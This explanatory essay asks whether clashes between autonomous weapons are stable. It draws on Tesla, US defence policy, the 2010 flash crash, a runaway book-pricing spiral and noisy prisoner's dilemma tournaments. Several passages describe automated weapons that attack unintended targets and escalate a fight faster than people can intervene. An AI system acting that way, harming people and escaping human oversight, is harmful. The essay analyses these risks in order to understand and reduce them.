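# Whether contests between autonomous weapons are stable

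## The hope that machines fighting machines would bring peace, and what "stable" means

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies have long used such weapons to shoot down incoming missiles, and armed forces are now extending them to aircraft, boats and small drones. Much of the public argument is about whether a machine can tell a soldier from a bystander, and who is responsible when it cannot. A separate problem arises when both sides in a confrontation deploy these weapons. Each side's machines then react to the other's, perhaps faster than any officer can follow, and fallible people designed both. Some writers have hoped that such a contest would be bloodless, or so plainly futile that nobody would start it. Others fear that a small mistake would grow into a battle before anyone could intervene.

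In June 1900 the inventor Nikola Tesla set out a route to peace through fighting machines in *The Problem Of Increasing Human Energy*. He first rejected the more popular idea that sufficiently destructive guns would end war, which he had long believed but now thought "a profound mistake". He argued that every new weapon attracts new talent and effort, which lead to the next weapon. Gunpowder made the knight's armour obsolete, but men went on fighting. Nor did he believe better defences would end war, since a navy can make its harbours impregnable and still meet an enemy on the high sea.

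Tesla based his own proposal on a claim about psychology. He argued that there will be bloodshed as long as men meet in battle, and that bloodshed keeps alive the "barbarous passion" behind the next war. He therefore wanted to take the men out and wrote that "machine must fight machine". Tesla thought weapons were already becoming faster and more powerful while needing fewer operators, and that this would continue until nations watched the fighting as "interested, ambitious spectators" and peace was assured. As a first step, he had built a crewless boat that he steered by radio. He wrote that the boat had a "borrowed" mind because the operator did its thinking. He promised a successor with its "own mind", able to carry out orders given far in advance and to distinguish what it ought to do from what it ought not, which could fairly be called an autonomous weapon.

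Tesla later dropped the idea of a duel between machines. *A Machine to End War*, which he dictated to the journalist George Sylvester Viereck for the magazine *Liberty*, casts robots as labourers and relies on a "wall of power" to bring peace. This would be a large plant firing streams of particles that would destroy anything approaching within 200 miles. Tesla reasoned that war would have no purpose if nobody could attack a country successfully. In 1900 he had considered a world of impenetrable walls and disliked it because he thought it would be bad for human progress. The article is often dated February 1937, as on the PBS website's copy, but Smithsonian Magazine's *Nikola Tesla’s Amazing Predictions for the 21st Century* gives the issue as February 9, 1935. The earlier date fits better because the editor's note puts Tesla in his seventy-eighth year, and he was eighty by 1937.

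Tesla's own objections weaken both versions. If each new gun prompts a rival's effort, so does each new fighting machine. He also gave no reason why a nation whose machines had lost would accept the result instead of sending people to fight. He admitted that earlier defensive devices had also been used for aggression, and said that battleships could carry some of the equipment for his wall. Another problem, which Sacks (2023) raises about present-day weapons in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, is that a government that risks no lives may find it politically easier to start or enlarge a fight. Both of Tesla's schemes also assume that the machines do what their owners want.

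### Who picks the target

There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and much of the discussion uses the American one. It comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive on how the American military may develop and use these weapons. The definition depends on who selects the target, not on how clever the software is. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that an operator sends against one particular formation of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself the whole way, while a missile sent to look for any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

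Many writers describe human control of a weapon in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself and a person can only watch and stop it. If nobody can stop it, the human is out of the loop. The American definition counts weapons in the last two arrangements as autonomous. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in American policy, although many people believe the policy requires one. The U.S. Department of Defense asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can exercise that judgment when deciding where, when and why to switch a weapon on. That wording may change, because President Donald Trump ordered a rewrite of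 the directive on June 5, 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends partly on how its owner chooses to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius drones of the American company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission unaided. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. A rival watching the drone has no obvious way to tell whether an operator is making that decision.

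Automating missile defence is an old and fairly uncontroversial choice. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, gives the example of the Phalanx, the last-ditch defence of American warships against anti-ship missiles. Its crew can set it to find and engage missiles automatically, because they could lose the ship while waiting for someone's approval. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, call such defences "automatic" to distinguish them from weapons that would roam in open and unpredictable surroundings. Automatic defences sit on ships, trailers or fixed sites and fire at objects within narrow limits. Altmann and Sauer concede that the boundary is blurred, since some of these systems also fire back at the source of an attack. The U.S. Department of Defense ordinarily requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons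 before development and again before fielding. It exempts weapons that an operator supervises and that protect a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against objects arriving too fast or in too great a number. Some offensive weapons have also been autonomous for decades. Just Security gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that seeks out and destroys enemy radars.

### Three meanings of "stable"

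Arguments over whether such weapons are stable often go wrong because the word has several meanings. Strategists usually mean crisis stability, where neither side gains by striking first when tension rises. Altmann and Sauer take their definition from the US Office of Technology Assessment, which in 1985 called nuclear weapons destabilising if they increased the incentive to attack in a crisis, particularly before there was time to gather reliable information.

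Engineers mean something else. They call a system stable if a small disturbance dies out. Suppose side A answers any hostile act with one *a* times as large, and side B answers with one *b* times as large. Once both have responded, the disturbance has grown or shrunk by the factor

g = a × b

which is the feedback gain. After *n* rounds the factor is g multiplied by itself *n* times. Below 1 the response is damped and the trouble fades; above 1 it is amplified. Let A be restrained, with a = 0.9, and B a little aggressive, with b = 1.2. The gain is 1.08, and the disturbance doubles about every nine rounds, although A always gives back less than it received. If B's figure falls to 1.1 the gain is 0.99 and the quarrel slowly dies. Real military responses do not come as multiples of a single quantity, but the arithmetic does bring out that restraint on one side may not be enough. It also separates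 growth from speed. Nine rounds between foreign ministries might take months and nine rounds between machines a few seconds, hence the fear of a flash war, a hypothetical fight that automated systems start or enlarge faster than people can stop it.

In the remaining sense, a contest is stable if it is predictable, meaning that the designers can work out beforehand how it will go. This is perhaps what a commander most wants to know before switching on any weapon.

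A contest can be stable in one of these ways and unstable in another. Sacks imagines a naval blockade of uncrewed vessels, locked in autonomous mode, that attack any foreign craft coming within a set distance. If the weapons work reliably and the rival knows it, Sacks calls the arrangement "Tripwire Deterrence" and rates it the most stable of the four cases he considers. In the others, the weapons are unreliable, or the rival doubts them, or both. The outcome of crossing the tripwire is predictable, and the arrangement does well on crisis stability as long as the rival cannot destroy the vessels from outside the line. But the reliability that deters an invader also guarantees that a cargo ship drifting across with a broken rudder would be attacked as an invasion fleet would be, which is a response far larger than the disturbance.

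### Errors and escalation

The blockade also illustrates three kinds of escalation. Escalation is deliberate when a government orders an attack knowing, and intending, that it will enlarge the conflict. Escalation is inadvertent when an intentional act crosses a line that the person responsible did not know the other side had drawn. For example, an admiral might push the blockade two miles outward for safety, unaware that the rival regards this as closing a strait. Escalation is accidental when it begins with an act that nobody in authority intended, such as the sinking of the drifting ship. Better communication between governments may prevent mistakes like the admiral's, but it cannot fix faulty software.

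A weapon can have two kinds of fault. A design error is a failure to meet the specification, as when a coding mistake makes the vessels open fire at twelve miles although the limit is ten. With a specification error, the system meets its specification, but the specification is wrong for the situation. For example, the order to attack every foreign craft within ten miles made no exception for a ship without steering. Engineers can catch design errors by comparing the weapon's behaviour with its specification, but that comparison cannot reveal specification errors.

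Either sort can produce what the U.S. Department of Defense calls an unintended engagement, an attack on people or objects that the commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The Department lists many possible causes, including coding errors, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations. It undertakes to reduce such attacks to "acceptable levels" rather than eliminate them, and observes that the only way to minimize the risk is never to fire. A person on the loop provides some protection, but less than one might expect. Leys mentions that Patriot missile batteries, whose operators had been trained to trust the software, fired on friendly forces in the Iraq War.

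### What one side can learn from testing

Thorough testing before a crisis can establish a good deal about one side's weapons, but how two systems behave together depends on both. Engineers on the side with a = 0.9 may measure that figure perfectly and correctly report that their weapon always replies with less than it receives. Yet the contest is damped only if the rival's figure is below 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11. Their tests can't reveal that figure because it is in the rival's classified software, and the rival's engineers have the same problem.

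The American rules call for tests against "adaptive adversaries" and analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour, but testers have to guess how an adversary would behave. Sacks notes that Washington and Beijing both keep the development and testing of these weapons secret, which also makes it hard for either to tell whether the other's systems are meant for attack or defence. A government could publish the rules its software follows, but that would show an enemy how to defeat it. Leys similarly argues that a perfectly predictable weapon is vulnerable to a more adaptable one, so some unpredictability is deliberate.

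Leys doubts that experience will teach rivals to predict how each other's machines behave. Competition pushes both sides to replace their systems, and lessons from an encounter between two old versions may not apply to the new ones. An onboard recorder, which the Pentagon's Defense Science Board has suggested, would show what a weapon did only after the shots had been fired. This is a strong argument against confident prediction, but it does not show that a clash is likely, since two untested systems may turn out to damp each other.

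### How much time there is for judgement

If nobody can predict the pair, the fallback is a person who notices trouble and intervenes. That takes time, and simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of how much there is:

time for judgement = distance ÷ speed − time to detect − time to intercept

Distance means how far away the threat is when the defender's sensors could first pick it up. Detection includes confirming what the object is, and interception runs from the order to fire until the threat is destroyed. For a nuclear attack, where interception is doubtful, the last term is the time needed to transmit and carry out an order to retaliate. The values below are round numbers for illustration.

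| Threat | Distance | Speed | Time to arrival | Detect and intercept | Left for judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range nuclear missile | 10,000 km | 5.5 km/s on average | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Sea-skimming missile, subsonic | 27 km | 300 m/s | 90 seconds | 40 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Sea-skimming missile, supersonic | 27 km | 900 m/s | 30 seconds | 40 seconds | none |
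| Small drone | 1 km | 20 m/s | 50 seconds | 15 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Network attack | 10,000 km | 200,000 km/s | 0.05 seconds | any | none |

Nuclear weapons are the most destructive and leave the most time to respond. Altmann and Sauer give 10 to 30 minutes for the warheads to arrive. The table uses 30 minutes, and with only 10, the same allowances leave no time. Even then, the deadline applies only to a government that must launch its missiles or lose them. A government with submarines that would survive the attack can wait, find out whether the warning was real, and respond the next day.

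Time pressure is a real problem at sea, because the curve of the earth hides a missile flying a few metres above the water until it is some 27 km from a radar on a ship's mast. Against the slower missile, the officer has 50 seconds, which is enough for a well-drilled officer to approve a shot but leaves little time to consider whether the radar is mistaken. Against the supersonic missile, a ship that relies on a human in the loop will be lost, and a human on the loop can do little except switch the system off beforehand. Detecting a missile farther away gives the officer disproportionately more time. If an aircraft's radar picks up the slower missile at 54 km, the time to arrival doubles to 180 seconds while the deductions stay at 40, so the officer has 140 seconds, nearly three times as long.

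An operator defending against a single small drone has 35 seconds, which is enough time to look at a screen and decide. If ten arrive together, the operator has only three and a half seconds for each. A group of drones can therefore leave too little time for human judgement even when each drone alone is slow enough to allow it.

A signal crosses 10,000 km of optical fibre in a twentieth of a second, faster than anyone can press a key, so only software can block it on arrival. But intruders may spend weeks inside a network before they do any damage, and a defender who finds them early can use that time to respond. A defender can also automate blocking an attack without automating the counterattack. The same is true of the missiles. Their speed is a reason to automate interception, but not the decision to retaliate or to fire first. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive exempts cyber capabilities,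 although this is where a person has the least time to react.

Competition, as well as physics, shortens the time available for decisions. Altmann and Sauer point out that a weapon has an advantage if it doesn't have to wait for a remote operator's command, so even two slow drones meeting in the air may be in a race to act first. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal decisions only where events move faster than humans can react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. He then acknowledged that a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" might force a different decision.

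## Two pricing programs and the 2010 stock market crash

Armed forces keep their weapons' software secret, so an outsider cannot measure the feedback gain of two opposed systems. Online sellers publish their prices, so in April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen could work out the gain of two competing pricing programs from a web page. Eisen describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how a colleague went to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new copies at more than $1.7 million each.

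Eisen reloaded the page repeatedly and found a pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Both rules were reasonable. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its long record of good reviews to attract a customer. It would then have had to buy the book elsewhere, so it needed a margin to cover the cost.

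Call bordeebook's price on a given morning P. Profnath's program responds with 0.9983 × P, and bordeebook's program responds with 1.270589 times that figure. After one round bordeebook's price is

1.270589 × 0.9983 × P ≈ 1.268 × P

The feedback gain is therefore about 1.268, and the price doubles in just under three rounds. The published prices fit this rate well. When Eisen's colleague first looked, the cheaper copy cost $1,730,045.91, so bordeebook's cost about $2.2 million. Ten rounds at a gain of 1.268 raise that to $23.7 million, the peak price on April 18.

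Profnath's program always set its price slightly below its rival's, so a test of that program alone would have found a damped response. To stop the climb, profnath would have had to undercut its rival by more than 21 per cent, because 1 ÷ 1.270589 is about 0.787. A discount of 25 per cent would have reduced the gain to 0.953, and the price would have fallen by about 5 per cent a round until it reached the lowest figure one of the sellers would accept, provided that seller had programmed in a minimum. Eisen remarks that neither program had a "built-in sanity check". Both sellers made a specification error, since each program followed its owner's instructions exactly.

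On April 19 profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 1.270589 times as much. One seller's correction was enough because the other's program copied it. Nobody had bought the book at the inflated price, so the episode did no harm. Each round took a day, and at that pace a climb from $135 to the peak takes about seven weeks. Either seller could have ended the spiral at any point, but the time available for judgement was of little use because neither was watching. Eisen and his friends were following the prices, and began to think about how to exploit sellers whose next price they could predict to five digits.

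### The afternoon of May 6, 2010

Far more than two programs trade in a stock market, and they respond to each other in thousandths of a second. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen, according to *The Flash Crash* by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016). Staff of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated together and released their findings on September 30, 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010). Another paper called *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the joint report at length.

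Prices had been falling all day and buyers were growing scarce. At 2:32 p.m. the fund company Waddell & Reed started an automated sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic system. The program was set to make its sales 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". Because the sale could itself raise the volume, keeping to a small share of trading was a weaker safeguard against moving the market than it seemed.

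Fast-trading firms and arbitrageurs bought many of the first E-mini contracts. The arbitrageurs sold the corresponding shares at the same time, which spread the pressure from the futures market to the stock market. The fast traders' programs then began trading contracts back and forth with each other. According to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the fourteen seconds before 2:45:27 while adding only about 200 to their holdings. As the volume rose, the fund's program sold faster.

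This loop also has a gain. If each contract the fund sells leads to *m* trades within the minute as other programs pass it around, the fund sells 0.09 × *m* contracts in the next minute for every one it sold before. Its sales therefore grow if *m* is above about 11. This is only an illustration, because most of the volume in the real market had nothing to do with the fund, but it shows how a cap on the seller's share of trading can fail to limit how fast it sells.

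By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Standing orders to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. According to the exchange's account, in a document on the SEC's website, the price fell 12.75 points in about the last 500 milliseconds. The last 6 points took 5 milliseconds and came from stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a chosen level. Each of these sales pushes the price down and may set off the next.

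At that moment a safeguard called Stop Logic halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had designed it for such cascades, and it acts when stop orders would move the price outside a preset range. Traders could still enter, change or withdraw orders during the pause. The market then reopened with an auction. Prices steadied from 2:45:33, and by 3:08 the E-mini had almost returned to its price before the drop.

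The pause applied to one contract, and trading in individual shares remained disorderly. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for $39.98 at 2:46, for one cent at 2:49 and for $39.51 by 2:50. At one point Apple's shares traded for almost $100,000 each. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40. The fall never activated the market-wide circuit breakers, and the halt that mattered was the exchange's own pause in the one contract. Altmann and Sauer mistakenly write that circuit breakers set up by the authorities suspended high-speed trading that day.

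### What caused the fall, and what ended it

Waddell & Reed rejected the blame. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the company said its sale was 1 per cent of the day's E-mini volume and that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily. The daily share is a weak defence because the company sold nearly half of its contracts in thirteen minutes, when buyers were already leaving. According to the joint report, the sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's net E-mini position since the start of that year.

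To examine the role of the fast traders, Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records of every E-mini trade, including the account behind it, for May 6 and the three trading days before. They used the earlier days to identify intermediaries, accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings, and then followed those accounts through the crash. The fastest intermediaries traded as they had before while prices collapsed, but the relation between prices and holdings changed among the slower ones. Together, the fast and slow intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts net, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

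The fast programs took part in Thursday's crash while behaving as they had on Monday, when the same behaviour was harmless. They neither broke down nor switched to an emergency mode. This is perhaps the most uncomfortable finding for anyone who tests automated weapons, because a system can pass its tests under ordinary conditions and then take part in a disaster without doing anything new.

In 2015 the US government named another suspect, the London trader Navinder Sarao. It accused him of "spoofing", which means trying to push the price down by placing large sell orders that he never meant to carry out. Aldrich and colleagues tested whether this could have caused the crash, using the full list of E-mini orders, millisecond by millisecond. Sarao's orders were at prices far from the market, and they found that imbalances between buy and sell orders at such prices had little or no effect on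 later prices. They think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash and find the joint report's explanation consistent with the data. They cannot rule out that some program was searching for such imbalances, because nobody outside the firms knows what the programs did. In their simulation, a crash becomes more likely as fast traders come to outnumber ordinary investors, who trade on what they think a company is worth.

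They also compared the day of the crash with August 9, 2011, when the exchange handled a record number of messages. Markets were under similar strain and prices followed a similar path, but without the sudden plunge and rebound. Heavy automated traffic in a strained market is therefore not enough to cause a crash.

Accounts of the recovery also differ. CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010), from the exchange's owner, credits the five-second pause with starting the rally by letting traders return. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that published prices for a large fund that tracks the same index had been arriving later and later since about the start of the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label these trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices they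 saw, and returned once they knew which ones were stale. On this reading, which Aldrich and colleagues call preliminary, the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

Nearly six years after the crash, researchers with a time-stamped record of every order in the contract could not say for certain what had started the fall or what had stopped it. After a clash between two navies, each navy would have only its own half of the record and good reasons not to share it.

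### The flash-war argument

Altmann and Sauer cite both episodes in an argument about autonomous weapons. Their first premise is that many fights will move too fast for a person to supervise the weapons. The defence analyst Paul Scharre makes the same point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, comparing war with stock trading, where people can't intervene within milliseconds.

The next premise concerns a crisis in which two swarms of autonomous weapons wait close to each other. Their software has a split second to respond to any sign of attack, and weapons that respond too late may be lost. Some signs will be false. Altmann and Sauer give the examples of a glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre and a malfunction. The two sides also cannot rehearse the encounter together. Altmann and Sauer then cite the book and the crash as evidence that runaway interactions between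 programs already happen.

Altmann and Sauer's remaining premise is that no authority over states could stop the fight, whereas an exchange can enforce one set of rules on all its traders. Scharre drew the same contrast in an article that CNAS (2018) republished, writing that "battlefields lack these fail-safes". He calls the result a flash war. Altmann and Sauer conclude that when both opponents have autonomous weapons, a false alarm could turn a crisis into a war, or a small war into a larger one.

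The premises about speed and missing authority are fairly secure. There is much less evidence that the software would meet a false sign with force, and with more force than the other side had used. The book's price soared because one seller had set a 27 per cent markup, and nobody has published a comparable figure for a weapon. Altmann and Sauer themselves allow that a swarm might evade instead of shooting back, which would bring the gain close to zero. They also report the view of some proponents that a machine can hold its fire because it has no instinct for self-preservation. However, the fear of losing the whole swarm gives commanders a reason to choose aggressive settings. The two market cases show that rules which look sensible separately can together produce a runaway result, but they are not evidence of which rules a navy will choose.

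According to a review by AI and Faith, Scharre turns to finance in his book *Army of None* because finance, like warfare, involves fast contests between adversaries in complex, uncontrolled surroundings. The book also covers Knight Capital, which accounted for 17 per cent of trading on the New York Stock Exchange until, in August 2012, faulty software cost it more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Because this was a design error inside one firm, it supports a general fear of accidents with automated weapons, but not the claim that two properly working systems would escalate in response to each other.

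### Why a clash could be harder to stop than a crash

One company ran the computer that handled every E-mini trade, so it could see all the orders and halt all the traders at once. Nobody lost by the halt because nobody else could trade either. A navy that switched off its own weapons for five seconds would let its opponent fire unopposed. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law urges military leaders to learn from the circuit breakers that regulators introduced for individual shares after 2010, but a breaker in one side's software would not stop its opponent's weapons.

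Exchanges can also undo trades, whereas nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. They cancelled many of the strangest trades from that afternoon, so an investor whose shares had sold for a cent could hope to get them back. CME Group asked for uniform rules on when to cancel trades.

Markets also have a natural source of damping. A good share at a tenth of its usual price is a bargain, so a steep fall attracts buyers as soon as they trust the prices they see. Losses in a fight don't reliably have this effect, since they may frighten a government into stopping or create a demand for revenge.

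### Why it could also be slower and smaller

Missiles are far slower than market orders. Suppose two warships are 27 km apart and each waits for a salvo to arrive before replying. At 900 metres per second, each salvo takes 30 seconds to arrive, so a full round takes a minute. At the book's gain, salvos would grow almost elevenfold over ten rounds, which would take ten minutes. An officer could intervene in that time, but a cabinet could hardly meet. Flight time gives much less protection if the software replies when it detects a launch, because the exchange can then move as fast as the sensors.

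Ammunition also limits an exchange of fire, whereas a price can rise indefinitely. Suppose two ships have 100 missiles each, the first fires one by mistake, and each then answers every salvo with twice as many. The first seven salvos are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 missiles. The second ship would then have to fire 128, but it has only 58 left. It fires those, the first ship fires its last 15, and the exchange ends after nine salvos. By then the ships have fired all 200 missiles, so the limit on ammunition stops the escalation too late to prevent what most people would call a battle.

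A battle also need not become a war, since political leaders still have to decide how to respond. In 2025 four researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. One of the six is unintended military action through an accident or a loss of control. The others are shifts in the balance of power, preventive attacks on a rising rival, easier aggression, social upheaval at home and bad advice from software. According to RAND's summary, none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders tend to manage crises instead of enlarging them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight add further restraint.

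This is a good reply to the claim that machines alone could start a major war, but a weaker one to the fear of a sudden and bloody clash, which can be a disaster without leading to a major war. The record of restraint also comes largely from crises in which leaders could deliberate before much had happened. If automated weapons have already sunk several ships before leaders first speak to each other, the crisis will be harder to manage.

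The sceptics' case is strongest for nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments will not let machines decide on nuclear use, because an enemy could feed them misleading data and because there are no past nuclear wars to train them on. American law also restricts giving machines that decision. But governments could still automate conventional systems such as patrol boats.

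Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, considers the evidence too thin to settle the question empirically, at least for nuclear forces. He expects the danger to vary over time. Users of a new technology may trust it too much and stop looking for errors, but knowing the risks could equally make them careful. He thinks the most important factor is whether a state believes its nuclear forces could survive an attack and strike back. A state with that confidence has less reason to gamble on automation at machine speed, so an opponent that doubts its forces would survive is more worrying.

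Control by political leaders is a safeguard only if they want to avoid war. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that wars often begin when an aggressor expects a quick and fairly easy victory, often because of some new technology. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* uses a mathematical model of two major powers in confrontation over a third country, in which autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the prospects of success and lowering the economic cost of fighting. Such a war would be deliberate and could begin even if every weapon on both sides worked as intended.

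## Computer tournaments in which programs retaliate by mistake

Some programs, unlike bordeebook's pricing program, only match what their opponent does. A single mistake can still start a cycle of retaliation between two of them. Researchers have studied such cycles for decades in a game called the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

In each round, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. For two patrols facing each other, cooperating might mean holding fire and defecting might mean shooting. The usual points are:

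| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

In a single round, A does better by defecting whatever B does. A gets 5 points instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. B is in the same position, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. If the players expect to meet again, each can punish a defection later, so cooperating may earn more points.

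### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs to play this game against one another, and reported the results in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). He received 14 entries and added a program that chose at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, and the program with the highest total score won. The winner, tit for tat, was also the simplest. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

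Two programs that always cooperate score 600 points each over 200 rounds, and two that always defect score 200 each. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full table of scores, in which the top eight programs averaged between 472 and 504 points a match and the ninth averaged 401. None of the top eight was ever the first to defect.

Axelrod concluded that the experts had been too competitive, too unforgiving and too pessimistic about how the other side would respond. An entry called Joss played like tit for tat, except that about one time in ten it defected after its opponent had cooperated, to gain a few extra points. Tit for tat retaliated against these defections, Joss retaliated in turn, and their match ended 230 to 225. Another entry, Downing, tried to estimate how its opponent reacted to its moves. It initially assumed that the opponent did not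 react at all, so it opened by defecting, and two copies playing each other scored only 202 each. Another entry, Friedman, answered a single defection by defecting for the rest of the match. It scored 207 against Downing, whereas tit for tat, which soon forgave the opening defections, scored 597.

These were specification errors, since the programs did what their designers intended. Axelrod's *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) describes a second tournament, in which 62 entrants knew the first results and tit for tat won again. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports running the surviving code on modern computers and finding a design error in the runner-up, Champion. The program, about a dozen instructions long, did not reset its count of the opponent's cooperative moves at the start of a match,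 so the count could carry over from the previous opponent. The corrected program came twelfth in the rerun, but nobody knows whether the error affected the original result.

Knight and colleagues ran the tournament 25,000 times, because some programs make random choices. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the runs and an entry by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent. Its victory also depended on the scoring. Rapoport and colleagues point out that tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, so it comes last if the ranking counts matches won instead of points.

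### After one mistaken defection

In Axelrod's tournaments, a program always made the move it had chosen. Suppose instead that two copies of tit for tat, A and B, are playing and A defects by mistake in the second round.

| Round | A | B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
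| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |

B punishes the mistake in round 3. A then punishes B's punishment, and the two take turns defecting, averaging 2.5 points each, until one of them makes another mistake. That mistake is as likely to make matters worse as better. If the program that was about to defect cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating. If the one that was about to cooperate defects, both keep defecting until there is another mistake.

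The long-run average follows from a symmetry. There are four possible states: both cooperate, only A defects, only B defects, or both defect. Without errors, the first and last states repeat themselves and the middle two swap. Now let each program make the wrong move with some small probability, independently of the other. A slip that turns one intended outcome into another is exactly as likely as the reverse slip. A pair that is equally likely to be in any of the four states will therefore still be equally likely to be in any of them a round later. Because errors eventually lead from every state to every other, the pair settles into this even split wherever it began. Its average score is

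(3 + 0 + 5 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.25

Two programs that tossed coins would do as well as two tit for tat programs that sometimes retaliate by mistake. Molander (1985) wrote in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit for tat's performance deteriorates drastically "at arbitrarily low noise levels".

The error rate determines how quickly the pair reaches its long-run average, but not the average itself. If each program errs 1 per cent of the time, its chance of cooperating is 91 per cent after ten rounds, 75 per cent after 34 and about 51 per cent after 200. A brief encounter will usually avoid this decline, unlike a year of daily encounters between two patrols.

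Errors do less damage when many different programs compete, but they still change the winner. When Knight and colleagues made 1 per cent of moves go wrong, cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent and tit for tat lost first place. Borufsen's program, which has routines for breaking out of alternating or mutual defection, finished tenth, ahead of tit for tat. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair to the original entrants, because many would have written more forgiving programs if they had known about the errors.

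### How much to forgive

A program can stop a feud by occasionally letting a defection pass. Let *p* be its chance of cooperating after the other side has cooperated, and *q* its chance of cooperating after a defection. If two copies play each other and each cooperates a share *s* of the time in the long run, then *s* must satisfy

s = p × s + q × (1 − s)

because each copy is responding to cooperation a share *s* of the time and to defection the rest of the time. Solving for *s* gives

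s = q / (1 − (p − q))

This is a special case of a formula that *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level* (2010) gives for any two such rules. With 1 per cent error, strict tit for tat has *p* = 0.99 and *q* = 0.01, so *s* is 0.01 ÷ 0.02, or 50 per cent. If the program forgives one defection in three, *q* rises to about 0.337 once errors are included, and *s* becomes 0.337 ÷ 0.347, or 97 per cent.

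*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) calls the difference p − q the degree of reciprocity. Squaring it gives the feedback gain when a program plays a copy of itself. The gain is about 0.43 for the forgiving pair, but 0.96 for the strict pair, whose retaliation fades so slowly that new mistakes keep it going.

More forgiveness brings more cooperation, but it also rewards an opponent that simply defects all the time:

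| Defections forgiven | Cooperation between two copies, 1% error | Average points per round | Points per round for an opponent that always defects (no errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 2.91 | 1.40 |
| 1 in 3 | 97% | 2.97 | 2.33 |
| all | 99% | 2.99 | 5.00 |

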